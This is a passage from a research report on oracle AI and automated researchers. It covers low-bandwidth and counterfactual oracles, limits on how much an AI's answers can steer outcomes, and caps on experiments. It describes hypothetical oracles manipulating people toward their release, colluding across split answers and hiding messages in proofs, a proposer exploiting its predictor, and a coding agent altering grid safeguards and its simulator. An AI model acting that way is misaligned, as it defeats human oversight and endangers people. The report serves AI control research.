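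On 25 machine-learning topics, this system scored 0.674 overall, compared with 0.596 for its strongest rival, and used 11.4 per cent fewer tokens. Its biggest advantage was in drawing conclusions that the results supported, where it scored 0.582 against 0.442. The rival also adapted to its own results, so the comparison shows the value of using results well but doesn't measure how much access to results helps. A language model assigned the scores, and expert reviewers might give lower ones.

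### Predicting experiments instead of running them

If a model could predict results accurately enough, an automated researcher could skip most of its experiments. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used predictions to train a model that proposes changes to the design and training of other language models. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every proposal, and measuring that reward by experiment means training a whole model. They estimate that 25,600 experiments would take about 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost over $16 million.

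Their predictor was GPT-6 Sol, with the results of 100 real experiments in its prompt. It estimated how much each proposal would improve the target model, and the proposer, a version of Qwen3.8-27B, learned from these estimates. Three times during training, Lin and colleagues ran the proposals that the predictor rated highest and added the measured results to its prompt, bringing the total to 200 real experiments. Based on their published settings, the predictor scored about 24,600 proposals, more than 120 for each real experiment.

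The predictions did not have to be very accurate. The predictor picked the better of two proposals for the same task 61 to 69 per cent of the time. Under the bell-curve assumptions used for the imagined recipes, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34 to 0.56 between predicted and real quality.

A version of the predictor that received no results beyond its original 100 records ranked 72 per cent of pairs correctly early in training but only 37 per cent by the end, which is worse than chance. The proposer had learned to exploit the predictor's mistakes. For example, the predictor overrated a change to the optimizer, the part of the training program that adjusts a model's parameters, for a family of models called NanoChat. The share of NanoChat proposals with this change rose from 30 to 79 per cent, then fell to 8 per cent when the predictor received real results for the change.

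Lin and colleagues also compared three ways of choosing the second 100 real experiments. The table shows the average improvement from the final proposals on new tasks, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text. The team measured this by training the models, which were ordinary language models that write one token after another.

| Choice of the second 100 experiments | Average improvement |
|---|---|
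| Random, before training | 14.76 |
| Random, from the proposer's latest ideas | 10.84 |
| Highest-rated, from the proposer's latest ideas | 17.06 |

All three versions used 200 real runs, so comparing them comes close to a direct test of adaptive experiments. Adapting improved the result by 16 per cent when it targeted the highest-rated ideas, which are the most likely to mislead the proposer. Choosing at random from the latest ideas was worse than fixing all 200 experiments in advance.

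The trained proposer did much better than GPT-6 Sol, which averaged 6.15 on the same tasks with 300 real results in its prompt. The proposer's training rewards came from predicted results instead of real experiments. Real experiments were still needed as the final test, because about 39 per cent of its proposals for these tasks made the target model worse and the predictor was not accurate enough to weed them out reliably.

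## Oracles limited to a short list of answers

The low-bandwidth oracle proposed by Armstrong and O'Rourke can only pick an answer from a list, L, that people write before they ask the question, whereas an automated researcher writes programs that a laboratory runs. In the most extreme version, L contains only "yes" and "no". *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) mentions the same yes/no restriction as a way to control what an oracle can do.

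Armstrong and O'Rourke start from the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it gets its highest possible reward for escaping, and that at least one possible output would lead people to release it. An oracle that could output anything would always choose such an output, so the designers leave all such outputs off the list of allowed answers. To allow more general answers, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones.

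The list supplies part of the question and the reward supplies the rest. Suppose L contains the names of 1,000 companies, and people want to know whose shares will rise most over the next week. The oracle names one, and a week later it receives:

reward = (|L| − rank) / (|L| − 1)

Here |L| is the number of answers on the list. The best performer earns 1, the worst earns 0 and the tenth best earns about 0.99. The reward can also be a subjective judgement, because a sufficiently intelligent oracle could work out what people hope for without a written definition.

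### What the design assumes

The design is safe only if no answer on the list is dangerous, so someone has to check each one. At a minute per answer, checking a 5-bit list of 32 answers takes about half an hour. Each extra bit doubles the time, so a 10-bit list takes about 17 hours and a 20-bit list takes about two years without a break.

A list of possible answers can look short but be too long to check. One entrant in Armstrong's *Contest* proposed giving an oracle a list of elements and compounds and asking for up to seven of them, each with a percentage, as the recipe for a new material. The oracle's reward would depend on the auction price of the property rights. With 1,000 substances to choose from, an answer carries about 100 bits, so there are far too many possible recipes for anyone to check them all. Another participant pointed out that the oracle could earn a high reward by inventing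 something so dangerous that governments would bid to keep it from each other.

The reward must also be episodic, meaning that people settle it at the end of a fixed period and nothing that happens later affects it. Otherwise, the oracle could give a series of individually harmless answers that together lead to its release. A commenter on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's post announcing the work, asked whether this simply assumes that the AI will behave well. Armstrong replied that people give the oracle its reward, so they can make the reward episodic and train the oracle that way. But a participant in the contest noted that training by gradient descent doesn't distinguish a model that optimizes only for reward in the present episode from one that also optimizes for reward in later ones. If both give the same answers in training, they get the same reward.

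Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, restricts what the oracle is rewarded for instead of how much information its answer can contain. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. Its answers can be any length because it earns nothing by influencing readers. The reward has to come from a proper scoring rule, such as one based on squared error, under which an honest estimate earns the most on average. The automatic system also has to be able to score the answer, so asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone would test the treatment after an erasure.

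A low-bandwidth oracle lacks this protection because people read the answers that earn its reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the problem with 26 fictional companies. When people see a prediction of a company's profit, the profit becomes 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network as a counterfactual oracle, and it learned to predict the profits that companies would make if nobody saw its answer. For a company that would earn 6, it predicts 6, and publishing that prediction raises the profit to 7.8. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would do best to announce 10.5, because the profit would then be 10.5.

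A good question for a low-bandwidth oracle is therefore one whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it. One contest entry asks for the line and type of the most serious bug in a program, which takes about 15 bits for 10,000 lines of code and four types of bug. Experts then search that line for that type of bug and reward the oracle according to what they find. Another entry, which shared the low-bandwidth prize according to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, asks which line of criticism of an AI safety plan deserves more thought. People spend equal time on the oracle's choice and on one drawn at random, then judge which was more useful. A short answer is valuable in both cases because people do most of the searching and thinking themselves.

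### A limit on steering

One of Armstrong's sample questions is which of his friends will surprise him most in the next fortnight. He considered it fairly safe because the list was so short that the AI would have only "three bits or so of optimisation power". The bound below, derived for this report from standard information theory, makes that idea precise. It is not a published result of Armstrong and O'Rourke.

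Let G be the oracle's goal, chosen at random from many possible goals, A its answer and Y the outcome. Let W be everything else that affects the outcome, including chance and the way people react to each possible answer. Suppose that G is independent of W and can affect the outcome only through the answer. A and W together then determine Y, so the outcome can't reveal more about the goal than they do:

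I(G;Y) ≤ I(G;A,W) = I(G;W) + I(G;A|W)

The first term on the right is zero because the goal is independent of the world. The second is at most the entropy of the answer, which cannot exceed log₂|L|. Therefore:

I(G;Y) ≤ log₂|L|

Over *m* answers, the oracle can produce |L|ᵐ different sequences, so the limit becomes *m* log₂|L|.

The left-hand side is Wentworth's measure of control. The derivation doesn't limit what the oracle observes, so the cap would be the same even if the oracle saw the complete state of the world before every answer, including the effects of its earlier answers.

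Two published ideas resemble this bound. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, apply similar reasoning in the opposite direction, from designer to AI, and prove that a *k*-bit message can carry at most *k* bits about the designer's preferences. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) uses a measure called empowerment, the most information that a system's action sequences can transmit to later outcomes. The paper treats each sequence as fixed in advance, whereas the bound above also covers answers chosen after feedback.

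Feedback determines how much of the cap an oracle can use. Suppose L contains 32 training recipes, so every oracle sends a 5-bit answer. An oracle with no information about the recipes does no better than a random draw from the list. An oracle with every test result can pick the best recipe, which gives it 5 bits of optimization power over a random draw. No oracle could reliably score more than 5 bits against this baseline, because a random draw has a 1 in 32 chance of matching its answer. In the earlier password example, observing 50 bits allowed a million bits of control, but only because the sender could transmit a million-bit message.

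The cap applies only if L includes everything the oracle can vary. If it can choose which minute of an hour to reply in, the timing adds almost 6 bits. A refusal counts as another answer, and *m* must include every copy's answers. The cap also doesn't cover goals that people already share, because people may achieve them without the oracle's help.

### What one bit can decide

The bound limits how finely an oracle can steer the outcome, but it doesn't limit how bad the outcome can be. One contest entry proposed asking an oracle whether to release an AI that its makers believed to be aligned. The answer is a single bit, but it could matter more than any number of long reports. A commenter objected that there was no obvious way to reward a correct answer, and warned against letting the oracle control people with one bit.

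Another entry proposed that people write a list of possible actions, carry out the one the oracle picks and later reward the oracle according to how good the consequences seem. A participant imagined a case where one action on the list would stop a hostile AI that is about to emerge. The oracle would pick a different action if the hostile AI, once in power, would give the oracle the maximum reward. With eight actions on the list, the oracle needs only a 3-bit answer to do this, and every action might look sensible to the people who wrote the list.

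*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) repeats the warning from *Thinking Inside the Box* that isolating an oracle gives little assurance of safety if its goals conflict with those of its users. A short list of answers adds protection that isolation alone doesn't, because a hostile oracle can't invent a plan or write a persuasive argument. The worst it can do is choose the worst option people have prepared. People can limit the damage by listing only options whose worst consequences they could accept, but they have to predict those consequences.

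### When safe answers combine

Suppose people trust no message longer than 5 bits but need a 10-bit answer. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that this can be dangerous even if each oracle's list contains only safe answers.

Two answers that are safe separately can be dangerous together. For example, opening either door of an airlock is safe while the other is shut, but opening both lets the air out. Someone who checks two oracles' lists of 32 answers each has checked 64 messages, but the oracles can produce 1,024 pairs of answers, any of which might be dangerous.

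If two oracles each give half of an answer, and people can't judge the first half until they have the second, the oracles can collude. Each supplies part of a message that leads to their release, and both then collect a higher reward than they would have earned by answering correctly. They don't need to communicate if each can predict what the other will do.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to verify the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before asking the second. The first oracle then gains nothing by preparing half of a dangerous message. In the learning-rate search, the first oracle could use its 5 bits to name the block of 32 settings that contains the limit. Two training runs would check this. The run at the lowest setting in the block should succeed, and the run at the lowest setting in the next block should collapse. The second oracle would name a setting within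 the block, and two more runs would check that.

Even with verification, the correct first half could also be the first half of a dangerous message. If one of the 1,024 pairs is dangerous, the chance of this is 1 in 32, assuming that all first halves are equally likely. In that case, the second oracle could complete the dangerous message by itself. But once people know the first half, they have only 32 complete messages to read before they ask the second oracle. They read 64 messages in all instead of 1,024, a saving much like that from a second round of tests.

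This remedy reintroduces multiple rounds, because the laboratory has to run an experiment between answers. It also requires a question that can be split into parts people can check. Half of an encryption key usually decrypts nothing, and people can't confirm that the best of 1,024 research projects is among the first 32 without learning a great deal about the others.

### A chain of oracles

One contest entry aims to get a longer answer without all this testing. It turns each low-bandwidth oracle into a counterfactual one and asks a series of them for advice, for example on building a better computer processor, with each oracle adding a short piece. If no erasure occurs, people read the pieces in order and follow the complete guide. If an erasure occurs, the series stops, and people try to build a processor from the advice they have so far.

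To score the oracle whose answer was hidden, its users draw a piece of advice at random from its list and try it. If the hidden answer matches the random one, the oracle earns the processor's score. The entry gives a score of minus infinity for a mismatch, which can't work as written because every answer would then have an expected score of minus infinity. Scoring a mismatch as zero, and using only positive scores for processors, solves the problem.

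Suppose the chain has 20 oracles, each with a list of 32 answers and a 1 per cent chance of erasure. People receive the whole 100-bit guide 82 per cent of the time. But an oracle's answer affects its reward only when an erasure occurs and the random answer matches, which happens once in 3,200 questions. An oracle that has to learn from its rewards would learn very slowly.

The entrant argued that the chain would be much safer than an equally long answer from one oracle. But nobody could check all 2¹⁰⁰ possible guides, so the chain's safety depends on the oracles' motives rather than on how short each answer is. A commenter on *Oracle paper* described how those motives might fail. An oracle could reason that if it writes an escape message, similar oracles have probably done the same, and that one of them may already be free and about to release it. Armstrong's contest rules required entrants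 who used several oracles on one problem to justify why that approach would work.

The chain also usually provides no feedback. The twelfth oracle gives its advice without any information on whether the first eleven pieces work, so the result is one long single-shot answer.

### Caps on an AI researcher

An AI researcher sends far more bits than any of these oracles. The table gives upper limits, and real systems use only some of those bits for steering because much of a program's text has to follow the rules of its programming language.

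| Arrangement | Most bits it can send |
|---|---|
| One yes/no answer | 1 |
| Two 5-bit answers | 10 |
| Twenty yes/no answers | 20 |
| Chain of twenty 5-bit answers | 100 |
| One 10,000-bit program | 10,000 |
| 100 such programs | 1,000,000 |

A 10,000-bit program is only about 1,250 characters long. The agents that worked on deception in small language models proposed 163 methods, each with its own training program, so 100 programs is a modest number for an automated researcher.

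An oracle design can be called "low-bandwidth" and still not belong near the top of the table. One contest entry under that heading asks an oracle to rank a million possible experiments by how much practical knowledge they would yield. People run three of the experiments, chosen at random, and reward the oracle if it ranked them in the same order as an expert panel. They then see the names of the oracle's top ten experiments, in random order, and which of the three it ranked highest and lowest. This information comes to about 180 bits, nine times as many as 20 yes/no answers.

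People could try to make an AI researcher more like an oracle by capping the number of rounds, the detail in each result or the size of each output. The table shows these caps applied to a researcher that would otherwise run 100 programs of 10,000 bits, one per round.

| Cap | Most bits it can send | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Five rounds | 50,000 | Less chance to correct mistakes |
| Pass/fail results only | 1,000,000 | Less guidance after a failure |
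| Each experiment from a list of 32 | 500 | No experiments that people haven't listed |
| Five rounds and a list of 32 | 25 | Both of the above |

A cap of five rounds still allows 2,500 times as many bits as 20 yes/no answers. The cap also has to count experiments, not submissions, because a single search program can run ten rounds. The loss from a cap varies with the problem. Stopping the myoglobin project after two rounds would have left it with 29 new binders instead of 213. The agents that corrected alignment faults made most of their progress early, so they would have lost much less under a similar cap.

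Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule about episodes also restricts the loop. If each experiment is a separate episode, the researcher gets no reward for an experiment that mainly helps it choose the next one. In the learning-rate search, a researcher rewarded for each successful run would keep testing low settings it already knew would work, instead of the more informative ones in the middle of the range. Rewarding the whole search would fix this, but would also give the researcher a reason to plan across several answers.

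Giving the researcher less detailed results limits what it can learn from them, but not what it can send. After 100 pass/fail results, it has received at most 100 bits about the world but could still have submitted a million bits of code. Withholding detail can also greatly reduce useful work, as it did when small models had only the original error messages to correct their plans in text games. In the Genentech screens, hiding the hit labels did little to reduce the language models' performance, but it would also have been a weak restraint because they relied mostly on what they already knew.

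Marklund and colleagues give a theoretical reason to limit what an AI learns about its surroundings. In one of their hypothetical examples, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated tests. A very capable agent loosens the thresholds for protective shutdowns and alters the simulator, which makes a catastrophic blackout possible. An agent that knows nothing about the grid would struggle to get even one change accepted, so it would be useless but fairly harmless.

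Between these extremes, they consider an agent that balances its imperfect reward against staying close to a default way of acting:

maximise: λ × (expected reward) − D(agent's choices ‖ default choices)

D is the KL divergence and λ sets how strongly the agent pursues the reward. Under Marklund and colleagues' assumptions, some reward and some positive λ give a better result than the default, however few bits people can supply about what they want. The proof doesn't show how to find that λ in practice, and they note that constraining an agent also limits how much value it can produce. A short list of answers imposes a similar constraint as a hard limit. If the default is a random draw from 32 options, no way of choosing among them can diverge from it by more than 5 bits.

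Restricting results can also backfire if the researcher keeps optimizing. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025), a paper on human feedback in training, argues that once a limited channel has delivered all the useful signal it can, further optimization fits the channel's quirks. A laboratory that reports only pass or fail would therefore also need to limit how long the researcher can keep trying to pass.

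Having an AI system choose each experiment from a list of 32 reduces the limit on its output from a million bits to 500 and leaves the feedback loop intact. This suits research in which people can list the useful experiments beforehand. The Cell Painting agent chose ten batches of 100 genes from a list of about 8,000, which amounts to about 7,600 bits. That is more than a low-bandwidth oracle would send, but the agent used those bits only to choose among genes that the researchers had already listed.

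Restricting answers to a short list does the most harm when progress depends on an idea that nobody has listed. Two examples are the paired prompts that corrected deception and the matching stretches of DNA that rescued the thrombin designs. A researcher restricted to a list could have used these ideas only if somebody else had thought of them first.

An output can be long and still carry few bits if the rules leave little choice about its contents. Another entrant suggested asking oracles for mathematical proofs in a formal language, on the assumption that a correct proof contains no hidden message. Armstrong replied that he could easily hide a message in extra lemmas and unnecessary steps. A participant proposed accepting only the shortest proof and requiring a second proof, never shown to people, that no shorter one exists. If there is only one shortest proof, the oracle's only choice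 is whether to provide it, so even a proof of several hundred pages carries at most one bit. But proving that no shorter proof exists may be much harder than proving the theorem. Most computer programs written for research have no unique correct form, because many different programs can pass the same tests.

Capping the output of an AI that chooses from a list also doesn't limit whoever writes the list. In one contest entry, three counterfactual oracles each draft an international agreement, for example to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and a low-bandwidth oracle picks the most promising. The choice carries only 1.6 bits, but each draft could carry many thousands. If a laboratory lets one AI write the experiments and another choose among them, it has to count the bits from both.
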